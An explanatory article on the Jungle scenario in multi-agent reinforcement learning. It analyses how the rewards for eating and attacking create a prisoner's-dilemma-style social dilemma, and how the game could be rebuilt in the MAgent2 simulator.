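# Negative-sum attack games in multi-agent reinforcement learning: the Jungle scenario and why it is hard to solve

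## What the Jungle scenario is and the ideas needed to follow it

Jungle is a game from multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. It takes place in a grid world, a board of square cells on which the agents act step by step. The agents earn reward by eating food and earn more by attacking one another, but the victim of an attack loses twice what the attacker gains. Researchers use the game to test whether agents can learn to share food when each can gain by attacking.

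### The rules and the rewards

*Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Jiang, Dun and Lu, 2018) introduced Jungle to test a neural network that lets each agent combine its own observations with those of its neighbours, the three agents nearest to it. The game runs on MAgent, a simulator for large numbers of agents on a grid. The standard version has 20 agents and 12 stationary pieces of food on a 30 by 30 grid. Each agent occupies one cell, knows its own coordinates and sees the 11 by 11 square of cells centred on it, about 13 per cent of the grid. At every time step it moves to or attacks one of the four adjacent cells.

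An agent eats by attacking a cell that holds food, so the result of an attack depends on what the target cell contains.

| Event | Reward to the agent |
|---|---|
| Moving | 0 |
| Eating (attacking food) | +1 |
| Attacking another agent | +2 |
| Suffering an attack | −4 |
| Attacking an empty cell | −0.01 |

In Jungle, the reward for eating is f = 1, the reward for attacking an agent is g = 2, and the loss that an attack inflicts is h = 4. The small penalty for attacking an empty cell discourages constant attacking, since without it such an attack would be penalized no more than taking a step.

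Agents in the standard game do not need to attack each other to eat, even though there are only 12 pieces of food for 20 agents. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) estimates a loose upper bound of about 0.95 on the average reward per agent per step, based on the distance between each agent and its nearest food at the start. If a piece of food could feed only one agent at a time, 20 agents could not average more than 12/20 = 0.6 from eating. The estimate therefore makes sense only if several agents can eat from one piece in the same step and the food does not run out. Each piece has four adjacent cells, so there is room for up to 48 agents to eat at once.

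The layout also limits who can attack whom. Two agents eating from the same piece of food stand either diagonally from each other or on opposite sides of it. An attack reaches only the four adjacent cells, so neither can hit the other without moving first. The danger comes from agents passing by or eating at another piece nearby. Yi and colleagues also note that agents are easy to attack where foods lie close together.

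### The name and its variants

Jiang and colleagues called the scenario a "moral dilemma", explaining only that attacking earns a higher reward than eating. Their paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, with Tiejun Huang as an additional author, so later work usually dates the game to that year. *Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused the game with the same board and field of view, and repeated the phrase. Yi and colleagues also kept the phrase, but they classed Jungle as a social dilemma game and described each attack between agents as a "negative-sum action". These two terms are more useful than "moral dilemma" because a reader can check their definitions against the reward table.

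*Q-MARL* (Vo and Lin, 2025) describes a Jungle game with different rules. An agent sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it and can move or stay idle, with no separate action for attacking. It earns +1 for each step it spends next to food and 0 otherwise. It dies and leaves the board once it has been adjacent to at least one other agent three times. Vo and Lin call this a difficult social dilemma and say that killing brings attractive short-term rewards, but they list no reward for killing. The harm in their game is the loss of all the food the dead agent would have eaten later. Scores from this version can't be compared with scores from the original, where the published rules include no deaths and the direct loss from an attack is the 4 points.

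### Jungle as a Markov game

The standard mathematical description of such a setting is a Markov game, a model of several agents acting step by step in a shared environment, each with its own reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) lists its parts as a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function for each player. In Jungle, the state is roughly the position of every agent and every piece of food. The 20 actions the agents choose in one step form the joint action. The simulator's movement rules define the transition function, and the table above gives the rewards.

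"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action, not on earlier states or actions. The model's older name is stochastic game, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace to a 1953 paper by Shapley.

The important part of the definition for Jungle is that each agent's reward depends on the joint action, not just on its own action. Assuming rewards add up, an agent that only eats can still receive −3 in a step, because it gets +1 for eating and −4 if another agent attacks it.

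Jungle is also a game of partial observation, in which an agent does not see the full state. Albrecht and colleagues list a limited field of view as a common form of this. In Jungle, an agent can see other agents up to five cells away in a straight line. Its view, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, contains no record of who attacked whom earlier, so an agent would need some form of memory to treat a habitual attacker differently from a harmless neighbour.

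### What an agent learns

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The rule can involve chance: a policy might attack an adjacent agent seven times in ten and otherwise eat. Learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward over time, and the usual measure of reward over time is the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Jiang and colleagues set γ to 0.96 in Jungle. At that rate a reward 17 steps away counts for half as much as the same reward now. Albrecht and colleagues offer another way to read the number: it is as if the game had a 4 per cent chance of ending after every step.

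An agent that eats at every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. If it first has to walk for ten steps, the return falls to about 16.6, since 0.96¹⁰ is about 0.66.

A Q-value is the learned estimate of the total discounted future reward from taking a particular action in a particular situation. Suppose two agents stand side by side, each next to its own piece of food. Continuing to eat is worth 25 to either agent. If one attacks the other once and then goes back to eating, and the victim neither leaves nor hits back, the attack is worth 2 + 0.96 × 25 = 26, slightly more than eating. Attacking at every step would be worth 50 if the victim stayed there forever.

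Agents do not work these values out in advance. In Q-learning an agent starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them from experience. After each step it compares its old estimate for the action it took with a target,

y = r + γ · max Q(o′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, o′ is what it observes next, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ that it could take then. It then shifts the estimate towards the target. Say that an agent strikes an empty cell and that its best next action has an estimated value of 20. The target is −0.01 + 0.96 × 20 = 19.19, and if the old estimate was 22, it comes down.

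Jiang and colleagues use a neural network to make the estimates because there are far too many possible views of the board to keep a separate entry for each. During training, the agent acts at random with a probability that starts at 0.6 and shrinks over time, so that it also tries actions that look poor. Otherwise, it picks the action with the highest Q-value.

### Independent learners and shared networks

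Q-learning in this form was designed for a single agent. The simplest way to use it with 20 agents is to make each one an independent learner, which learns from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment, like the food and the edges of the board.

The other agents are learning too, which creates a problem called non-stationarity. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains this problem in terms of the transition function. From one agent's position, the probability of each next state depends on what the others do, so it changes whenever their policies change, even if the rules of the game stay fixed.

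The two agents at their food show how this affects a Q-value. The attack was worth 26 as long as the victim never hit back. If the victim learns to strike back once, on the next step, the attack is worth 2 + 0.96 × (1 − 4) + 0.96² × 25 = 22.16, which is less than the 25 for continuing to eat. Eating is now the better action, even though the board and the reward table have not changed. An independent learner can only find out from later experience that its old estimate no longer holds, and by then the other agent may have changed again.

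Many experiments combine this kind of learning with parameter sharing, which means training one network on the experience of all agents, each of which then acts on its own observation. Agents with the same network still behave differently because they see different things from different positions. One network can serve 20 agents or 50, which is partly why Jiang and colleagues share weights among all agents. Willis and colleagues did not share parameters in their experiments on other games, so that agents could learn different policies.

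Sharing a network does not give agents a common interest. When one agent attacks another, the network is trained on both agents' experiences. The attacker's +2 raises the value of attacking in the attacker's situation, while the victim's −4 lowers the value of whatever the victim was doing. The training target does not subtract the victim's 4 from the value of the attack, so the network can learn both that attacking is good and that standing near others is dangerous. Because the agents share the network, a change towards or away from attacking reaches all of them in the same update.

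### Negative-sum attacks and social dilemmas

A game is zero-sum if the rewards of all players always add up to zero, as when the winner of a chess game gets +1 and the loser −1. Whatever one player gains, the other loses. An attack in Jungle is worse than that. It gives the attacker 2 and takes 4 from the victim, so it changes the total reward of the two by

g − h = 2 − 4 = −2.

An attack of this kind is called negative-sum because it takes more reward from the victim than it gives the attacker. Each attack lowers the agents' total reward by 2, while eating adds 1 and takes nothing from anyone, so two meals by any agents offset one attack. The term applies only to the attack, and Jungle as a whole is a general-sum game, meaning that the agents' rewards need not add up to any fixed total. If the agents mostly eat, the total is positive.

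In a social dilemma, each agent does better by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all act selfishly. The classic examples are matrix games, in which two players each choose once and a payoff matrix gives the result. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) treats matrix games as a special case of Markov games, with a single state that both players see in full. In other Markov games, an agent cooperates or defects through its whole policy, over many steps.

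Willis and colleagues turn this into three conditions. To apply them, one first has to sort policies into cooperative and selfish ones. First, the group's total reward must be higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects. Second, each agent must earn more by defecting for at least some behaviour of the others. Third, every agent must prefer everyone cooperating to everyone defecting. Jungle seems to fit if cooperating means eating without attacking and defecting means attacking whoever comes within reach. An attack lowers the group's total reward by 2, whereas a meal raises it by 1, but an attack gives the attacker twice the reward of a meal. A population that only attacked would have a negative average reward.

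Jungle is still an unusual sequential social dilemma. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides these dilemmas into two kinds: public goods dilemmas, where individuals must give something up to provide what everyone enjoys, and commons dilemmas, where they use up a shared resource. In both, selfish acts benefit the individual immediately, while the damage to the group builds up over time. In Jungle, agents don't have to provide the food and can't exhaust it. An attack harms one particular victim, in the same step that the attacker gains.

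Policies are also harder to sort than they look, because an agent that avoids all the others and the food near them never attacks anyone but adds nothing to the total. Learning in Jungle can end in mutual harm, where agents attack each other often and most of them lose by it. It can also end in mutual avoidance, where agents forgo food because they have learned to expect attacks near it. Both Jiang and colleagues and Yi and colleagues describe this avoidance as "hesitation".

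## How the rewards for attacking create a social dilemma

Individual and common interest conflict in Jungle even when only two agents meet. Suppose two agents stand side by side, each next to its own piece of food, and each either eats or attacks the other in a single time step. Assume that neither moves, that both attacks land if both agents attack, and that the rewards for different events in a step add up. An agent that eats while being attacked then gets 1 − 4 = −3, and two agents that attack each other get 2 − 4 = −2 each.

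| First agent's reward, second agent's reward | Second agent eats | Second agent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent eats** | 1, 1 | −3, 2 |
| **First agent attacks** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the second agent eats, the first gets 2 from attacking and 1 from eating. If the second agent attacks, the first gets −2 from attacking and −3 from eating. Attacking is better by 1 point in both cases, so a self-interested agent will attack whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call such an action strictly dominant. When both agents attack, each gets −2, which is 3 points less than if both had eaten.

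This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the puzzle to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who discussed it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the name to Albert Tucker, who added the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess. The four payoffs are usually written T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, and here the order is 2 > 1 > −2 > −3. Mutual attack is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither agent can gain by changing its own action alone. The argument requires only that each player knows its own payoffs, so it suits agents that learn only from their own reward.

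Now suppose there is no food in reach. The alternative to attacking is something harmless, such as a step that leaves the two agents side by side, and it earns 0. The four payoffs become 2, 0, −2 and −4. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a harsher one. The gain from attacking rises from 1 to 2 because the attacker gives up no meal, while the advantage of mutual restraint over mutual attack falls from 3 to 2. Agents that cross paths on the way to food therefore have a stronger reason to attack than agents that are already eating. (A move can also take an agent out of reach, an option that these two-action games leave out.)

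### When the rewards produce a dilemma

With f for eating, g for attacking and h for the loss from an attack, the payoffs beside food are T = g, R = f, P = g − h and S = f − h. Attacking tempts an agent when g > f. The other agent's choice makes no difference to this comparison, because an agent under attack loses h whether it eats or attacks, and so h cancels out. Universal attack is worse than universal eating when g − h < f, or h > g − f. The rewards therefore create a prisoner's dilemma when

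0 < g − f < h.

Many definitions also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. In this game, that means 2f > g + f − h, which simplifies to h > g − f, the same condition as before.

An attack is negative-sum under a different condition, h > g. The two conditions can come apart, as the examples below show.

| Case | Condition | Example f, g, h | Both eat | One attacks (attacker, victim) | Both attack |
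|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No temptation | g < f | 3, 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 2, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Efficient attack | h < g − f | 1, 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Dilemma, though the attack itself adds to the total | g > f and g − f < h < g | 1, 2, 1.5 | 1, 1 | 2, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Dilemma with a negative-sum attack (Jungle) | h > g > f | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

A negative-sum attack is neither sufficient nor necessary for a dilemma. In the first example, the victim loses 4 and the attacker gains 2, but there is no dilemma because eating gives the attacker more. The third example is a dilemma even though the attack adds 0.5 to the pair's total. The attack replaces a meal worth 1, so the pair still loses by it. Whether there is a dilemma depends on how much more the attacker gains by attacking than it would otherwise have earned.

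A game from Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-making*, falls exactly on the border. Each of three people secretly puts a blue or a red poker chip in an envelope. A blue chip earns its owner $1, while a red chip earns its owner $2 and costs each of the other two $1, so the red chip's effects add up to zero. Each person is $1 better off choosing red, whatever the others do, but they all get nothing if everyone chooses red and $1 each if everyone chooses blue. Dawes defines a social dilemma as a game in which each player has a dominant choice, but all prefer the result of everyone making the other choice. A footnote adds that if the loss to society did not outweigh the defector's benefit, the result would be mere redistribution and hardly a dilemma. The benefit here is the extra amount a defector earns, which is g − f in Jungle, not all of g.

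Away from food, f is in effect 0 and the condition for a dilemma becomes 0 < g < h, so a dilemma exists there only if the attack is negative-sum. If h were 1.5, two agents that met on an empty part of the board could keep hitting each other and each gain 0.5 per step without ever eating. In Jungle, h = 4, so every attack lowers the total reward wherever it happens, and food is the only source of reward for the group as a whole. Mutual attack also gives each agent a negative reward, so an agent does better by staying out of reach and doing nothing than by joining a fight.

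### Restraint as a donation

The one-step game has the same form as the donation game, a standard model in research on the evolution of cooperation. In *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, a cooperator gives up a payoff of c so that the other player gains b, with b > c > 0, and a defector does nothing. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

In Jungle, an agent that eats when it could have attacked gives up g − f = 1 and spares its neighbour h = 4. Setting c = 1 and b = 4 gives T = 4, R = 3, P = 0 and S = −1. Mutual attack in Jungle leaves both agents at −2, so subtracting 2 from each payoff gives the original 2, 1, −2 and −3. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* points out for the same game that adding a constant to every payoff leaves game theory's predictions unchanged. That holds only while both agents must play.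 If one can leave, it matters a good deal that mutual attack yields −2 rather than 0.

The ratio of cost to benefit measures how severe the dilemma is. In Jungle, it is 1/4 beside food and 2/4 away from it. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) explains why the donation game gets harder as the cost c approaches the benefit b. When c = b, mutual cooperation yields no higher payoff than mutual defection, and no strategy, however long its memory, can make cooperation a best reply. The paper's simulations include a cost of 0.95 for a benefit of 1. Jungle's ratios are far lower, so agents have a lot to gain as a group by not attacking. If learning agents keep attacking anyway, the reason is probably not that cooperation offers too small a gain.

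The donation game also satisfies R + P = T + S, a condition called equal gains from switching. In Jungle, both sides equal −1. If two players meet repeatedly, their overall payoffs depend only on how often each cooperates, not on when. Dawes uses an older term, "separable", for games in which each choice gives one amount to the chooser and another to the other player, and each player's payoff is the sum of the amounts they receive. Jungle's reward table has this form, since eating gives 1 to the eater and 0 to the neighbour, while attacking gives 2 to the attacker and −4 to the neighbour.

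Changing f, g and h can make the dilemma milder or remove it, but because the payoffs are additive, it cannot turn the encounter into Chicken or Stag Hunt, two other well-known social dilemmas. *On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* proves that the prisoner's dilemma is the only symmetric two-player, two-action game that can represent an additive donation game in which helping lowers the helper's own net payoff.

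### Greed and fear

In Chicken, also called the Snowdrift game, a player gains by defecting only if the other player cooperates. Researchers call this incentive greed. In Stag Hunt, a player gains by defecting only if the other player also defects, an incentive they call fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, define greed as the payoff difference T − R and fear as P − S. They stress that the terms describe only the payoffs, not the players' feelings.

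In Jungle greed and fear are both g − f, or 1 point beside food and 2 points away from it. The word "fear" is a little misleading here, because hitting back gives no protection. An agent that attacks its attacker still loses 4 and merely earns one point more than it would from eating. (In the game Gathering, by contrast, a hit can remove the rival for a while.)

Kitts and colleagues also describe an index by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in which greed and fear are interchangeable. It divides R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, by T − S, and approaches 1 as the incentives to defect vanish. For Jungle, the index is 3/5 = 0.6 beside food and 2/6 ≈ 0.33 away from it.

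A single number may not be enough to describe how payoffs affect cooperation. The experiments in *Cooperation in PD Games*, on four one-shot prisoner's dilemmas played for money, suggest that the payoffs linked to fear and to greed are both important predictors of what people do. Several other studies reviewed by Kitts and colleagues found that people respond more to greed, while others found that either motive can undermine cooperation. In Kitts and colleagues' own simulations, each agent on a grid played its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one. Greed and fear had different effects on how far cooperation spread, even though individual agents responded to both in the same way.

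No choice of f, g and h can separate the two motives in Jungle's one-step game, because both always equal g − f. To find out which motive drives learned attacks, a researcher would have to break the additive rule, for example by making an agent that attacks lose less when another agent hits it.

### More than two agents

An agent beside food has three other adjacent cells, so up to three agents can attack it in the same step. If we again assume that losses add up, an agent with k attackers gets f − kh if it eats and g − kh if it attacks one of them. With three attackers, it gets −11 for eating and −10 for attacking. Each extra attacker lowers both rewards by the same amount, so attacking is still better than eating by 1 point.

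Jungle differs from the usual way of extending the donation game. In *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, a player takes the same action towards all its neighbours, so a cooperator with four neighbours gives up reward four times and helps all four. An agent in Jungle takes one action per step and can hit only one victim. If it holds back, it gives up g − f once and spares only the neighbour it would have hit.

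The effect on a whole group is easy to work out, because every attack that lands has exactly one victim. Suppose every agent has both food and a neighbour in reach, and a share x of them attack while the rest eat. The average reward per agent is

(1 − x)f + xg − xh = 1 − 3x.

It falls from 1 when nobody attacks to −2 when everyone does, and it reaches zero when a third of the agents attack.

Suppose that 20 agents each have food in reach and that each attacker picks its victim at random from the other 19. This ignores distance, so it is only a rough picture of the real game. If m of the others refrain from attacking, an agent is attacked (19 − m)/19 times on average. Its expected reward is then 1 − 4(19 − m)/19 if it eats and 2 − 4(19 − m)/19 if it attacks. As m increases from 0 to 19, the expected reward for eating rises from −3 to 1, and the expected reward for attacking is always 1 point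 higher.

Such a plot is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Dawes, building on a proof by Henry Hamburger, shows that when the plot is two straight lines of equal slope, the game is equivalent to every player playing a separable prisoner's dilemma with each of the others at once. In that case, the two-agent analysis also applies to the group.

The diagram can also show how many agents must refrain together before they benefit from doing so. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls this the minimum viable coalition size and notes that when it is larger, resolving the dilemma generally takes more coordination. With random victims, at least 6 of the 20 agents must refrain for each of them to do better than the −2 they get when everyone attacks, or at least 11 if there is no food in reach. On the actual board, two agents whose only neighbours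 are each other could benefit from refraining as a pair, so nearness may make cooperation easier to start than these figures suggest.

An attacker in Jungle also bears none of the damage from its own attack, whereas a defector in a typical commons dilemma bears some of the damage it causes. In one of Dawes's examples, ten people each graze a 1,000-pound bull on a shared pasture. When one owner adds a second bull, the weight of every bull falls to 900 pounds. That owner gains 800 pounds and the other nine lose 100 each, so the total falls by 100. The owner's two bulls are lighter too, so the owner bears part of the damage. In Dawes's general version, this part shrinks as the group grows, which makes defecting more tempting in larger groups. In Jungle, the attacker's share is zero at any group size, so the temptation to attack does not grow with the number of agents.

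### From actions to policies

So far, "cooperating" has meant taking one action in one step. Over a whole game, it describes a policy, and Joel Leibo and colleagues argue in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that a policy's cooperativeness is usually a matter of degree. For example, an agent may attack once in a hundred steps, or only when nobody is likely to hit back.

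Their formal definition starts with a two-player Markov game and two sets of policies that do not overlap, one said to implement cooperation and the other defection. Take a policy π^C from the first set and a policy π^D from the second. Let V(π, π′) be the expected discounted return to a player that follows π while the other follows π′, starting from state s. The four payoffs are then

R = V(π^C, π^C), P = V(π^D, π^D), S = V(π^C, π^D), T = V(π^D, π^C).

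The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states s for which these payoffs satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S, so mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S, so mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting or being the one exploited.
4. T > R (greed), P > S (fear), or both.

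Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, use a stricter definition that requires greed and fear together.

Leibo and colleagues sort policies into the two sets using a measure of behaviour, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, policies above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. They then estimate the payoffs by training some policies in conditions that make aggression or selfishness likely and others in conditions that don't, having pairs of them play whole episodes against each other, and averaging the rewards. In their hunting game Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when it is caught, this produced payoffs of all three types (prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt) depending on the settings. The same set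 of rules can therefore give different dilemmas at the level of policies, and the payoffs for single actions do not determine which one.

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) extended the definition to any number of players by replacing the payoff matrix with Schelling diagrams. Greed means that defecting gives a higher reward than cooperating when most of the others cooperate, and fear means that it does so when few of them cooperate. To draw the diagrams for two of their games, they changed the environment to force some agents to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, for example, where apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) includes the same kind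 of check for four environments.

### Which conditions Jungle meets

Jungle has 20 players, so the version by Hughes and colleagues applies. As before, cooperative policies eat without attacking other agents, and defecting policies attack any agent within reach.

The conditions on the group's total reward follow almost directly from the reward table, because only meals raise that total and every attack lowers it. If cooperative agents eat about as much as the board allows, no group that includes attackers can reach a higher total. Mutual cooperation is therefore better than mutual defection, and taking turns at attacking does not raise the total. A peaceful agent is also better off among other peaceful agents than among attackers, if the attackers reach it often enough to matter.

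Greed and fear are harder to establish over a whole game. An attack earns 1 point more than a meal, but only if there is a victim in reach. An agent that leaves its food and walks three steps to find one gives up three meals, so it needs more than three hits to come out ahead, even before discounting and the walk back. If the victim leaves after the first hit, the agent would have earned more by staying at its food. An agent that stays at its food and attacks only those who come next to it loses no meals to walking. Greed therefore probably holds for agents that wait for victims, and often fails for agents that go looking for them. Fear is also uncertain, since a peaceful agent in a group of attackers might do better than it would in the one-step game by eating away from the others.

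Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues report the payoffs needed to settle this. Both measured average reward for whole populations trained by the same method, and Jiang and colleagues also counted attacks, which could serve as the measure of aggressiveness. But greed and fear depend on what happens when peaceful and aggressive policies play on the same board. This never happens in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, because all agents share one network.

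The definition by Willis and colleagues is easier to meet on this point, since a neighbour that keeps eating and neither leaves nor hits back is enough to show that an agent can gain by defecting. Their condition on the total reward is stricter, because an agent's cooperation must raise the total whatever the others do. This always holds in the one-step game beside food, where eating instead of attacking raises the total by 3. Nobody has checked whether it holds for learned policies in Jungle. Those policies could affect where other agents go and so change how much everyone eats.

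Jungle is therefore clearly a social dilemma in a single encounter, but only plausibly one over the whole game. One could make the missing measurement without much difficulty by preventing some of the 20 agents from attacking others, training the rest on their own rewards, and plotting each group's average return as the number of peaceful agents rises from 0 to 20.

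## How an attack game is built in a grid-world simulator

To make that measurement or try other rewards, a researcher has to write Jungle's rules in a form a simulator can run. Details such as whether a hit can kill or how far an attack reaches can change the dilemma as much as the values of f, g and h do.

### MAgent and MAgent2

Jungle runs on MAgent, a platform for experiments with hundreds to millions of learning agents (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017). A fast C++ engine moves the agents around a grid, and researchers describe the board, the agents and the rewards in Python. One graphics processor can host up to a million agents, partly because they share a network. Zheng and colleagues also train an embedding (a short list of numbers) for each agent's ID so that agents sharing the network can behave differently.

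The Farama Foundation, which looks after open-source reinforcement learning tools, maintains a newer copy of the code called MAgent2. Its *MAgent2 Documentation* (2022) lists six ready-made games: Adversarial Pursuit, Battle, Battlefield, Combined Arms, Gather and Tiger Deer. Jungle is not among them, so anyone who wants to run it in MAgent2 has to configure it.

A configuration consists mainly of agent types, groups and reward rules. The Farama Foundation's *Config* page lists the settings for an agent type, which include health, damage, speed and view range. Health is how much damage an agent can take before it dies, and damage is how much health its attack removes. Speed is the radius within which an agent can move in one step. A speed of 1, as in Jungle, lets it reach the four adjacent cells, while a speed of 3 lets it reach 28 cells.

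Agents may also recover health over time. In the Farama Foundation's Battle, a game between two armies, each agent starts with 10 health, loses 2 per hit and regains 0.1 per step. Five attackers can therefore kill an agent in one step, while a lone attacker needs six hits in a row. A lone attacker that hits only once every 20 steps never kills its target, because the target regains the lost health between hits.

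In every MAgent2 game, an agent either moves or attacks in a given step, as the Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* page explains. An agent that has to walk to its victim therefore earns nothing on the way. According to the same page, an agent sees the remaining health of another agent in its view as a fraction of the maximum, so past damage can be visible to others. An agent's observation can also include its own last reward, from which it would learn that it had been hit, but not by whom.

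A group is a set of agents of one type. Battle ignores attacks on members of an agent's own group, but in Gather, all agents are of one type and can kill each other. In a Jungle-like game with a single group, the builder must make sure attacks within the group take effect.

### A Jungle-like game in pseudocode

A reward rule consists of an event, one or more receivers, and a value for each receiver. An event might be "a attacks b", where a and b stand for any members of chosen groups. Other events include killing, colliding, dying and being at a certain place. Researchers can combine events with "and", "or" and "not".

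*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the conference version of the same paper, gives an example rule from Pursuit, a game of predators and prey. When a predator attacks a prey, the rule gives the predator +1 and the prey −1, so the attack is zero-sum. Jungle needs a rule of the same form with different numbers.

```
board          30 × 30 cells

type forager   health 1000, damage 1, speed 1, view radius 5
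               attacks reach the 4 adjacent cells
               every attack earns −0.01
type food      health 1000, speed 0, never attacks

group F        20 foragers
group D        12 pieces of food

a, b           any two members of F
d              any member of D

rule 1         event: a attacks d    receiver: a       value: +1.01
rule 2         event: a attacks b    receivers: a, b   values: +2.01, −4
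```

The designer first defines the agent types. A view radius of 5 gives an agent a field of view 11 cells wide. Health values are set high enough that nothing dies during a game. Test games in Jiang and colleagues last 120 steps, and four attackers hitting the same target for that long remove at most 480 health. Food is a type of agent that never moves, which is convenient because the object of "attacks" has to be a member of some group.

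Jungle gives a penalty of 0.01 only for attacking an empty cell, but MAgent2's built-in attack penalty applies to all attacks. The rules therefore add 0.01 to the other two rewards, so that they come to +1 and +2 after the penalty. Without this adjustment, the rewards would be 0.99 and 1.99, and the temptation g − f would still be 1.

Rule 2 gives the victim a negative reward. If the victim were not a receiver, h would be 0 and attacking would be better for the pair than eating. The Farama Foundation's example reward rule rewards only the attacker, so in a game built that way the harm has to come from lost health or death. When two agents attack each other, they trigger rule 2 twice, and each is the attacker once and the victim once. If the engine applies the rule both times, each agent gets 2 − 4 = −2, which matches the payoff matrix for a single encounter.

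The experiment with peaceful agents takes a little more work because agents eat by attacking, so removing the attack actions would starve the peaceful ones. One solution is to put the peaceful agents in a second group and replace any attack they make on another forager with a wasted step.

### What the published rules leave open

Anyone who rebuilds Jungle has to decide whether food lasts, whether agents can die, and whether attacks take effect before moves. Jiang and colleagues write that the food is fixed in place but don't say whether it runs out. They describe deaths and replacements for their version of Battle but mention neither for Jungle. The README that Jiang and Lu wrote for the released code explains the learning method but not the rules of the game. A later release by Jiang, Dun and colleagues contains a different game, Surviving, in which 100 agents lose health at every step,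 regain it by eating, and have no attack action.

In the paper's tests with 50 agents and 12 pieces of food, agents trained by ordinary Q-learning with a shared network averaged 0.20 points per step and made about nine attacks each in a 120-step game. Their total reward was about 0.20 × 50 × 120 = 1,200. Roughly 450 attacks had lowered that total by 900, so the agents must have eaten about 2,100 meals. If each piece of food fed only one agent per step, 12 pieces could provide at most 12 × 120 = 1,440 meals. So several agents must be able to eat from the same piece at once, and a piece must either last for many meals or come back almost immediately.

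Every attack also has one victim, so these agents took about nine hits each on average. In Jiang and colleagues' version of Battle, an agent dies after six hits. Jungle can't have the same limit unless agents heal or new ones replace the dead. The simplest reading is that agents don't die, but replacement would also fit the figures.

They also do not specify the order of attacks and moves, which affects how well an agent can defend itself. Suppose an attacker has just stepped next to an agent that is eating and will attack on the next step.

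| Victim's choice | Reward if attacks take effect first | Reward if moves take effect first |
|---|---|---|
| Keep eating | −3 | −3 |
| Step away | −4 | 0 |
| Attack back | −2 | −2 |

If the simulator resolves attacks before moves, a victim that steps away still takes the current hit but may avoid the next one. If it resolves moves first, the victim can dodge but misses one meal, and the attacker loses 0.01 for hitting an empty cell. Resolving moves first makes attacks less reliable, but also gives agents more reason to leave their food whenever another agent approaches. Two teams that rebuilt Jungle from the paper could choose different orders and get different behaviour from the same reward table.

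### Who can hit whom

The position of the food also affects how tempting an attack is. If one piece of food is at (0, 0), far from any other, agents can eat it from four cells, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). An agent at (1, 0) that wants to hit another at (0, 1) must first step to the corner cell (1, 1), where it can't reach the food.

If the victim stays where it is, the attacker earns 0, 2 and 2 points over three steps, for a total of 4. Eating would have earned it 1 point per step, for a total of 3. The attacker is behind after the first step, level after the second and ahead only after the third.

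If the victim leaves after the first hit, the attacker needs another step to get back to a place where it can eat. It earns 0, 2 and 0 over the three steps, 1 point less than if it had stayed. A trip with n hits takes n + 2 steps and earns 2n points, so it earns more than staying only if the attacker lands at least three hits. The agent on the opposite side of the food is even harder to reach, because the attacker must move at least three times before its first hit.

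An isolated piece of food therefore partly protects the agents around it. The payoff matrix for two agents that can eat or attack without moving applies only where their eating places are adjacent, which depends on the distance between pieces of food. Distances in the table are in grid steps and ignore the edges of the board.

| Distance between two pieces of food | Eating places around the pair | Adjacent pairs of eating places |
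|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 6 | 2 |
| 2 steps, in a straight line | 7 | 0 |
| 2 steps, diagonally | 6 | 0 |
| 3 steps, in a straight line | 8 | 1 |
| 3 steps, around a corner | 8 | 3 |
| 4 steps or more | 8 | 0 |

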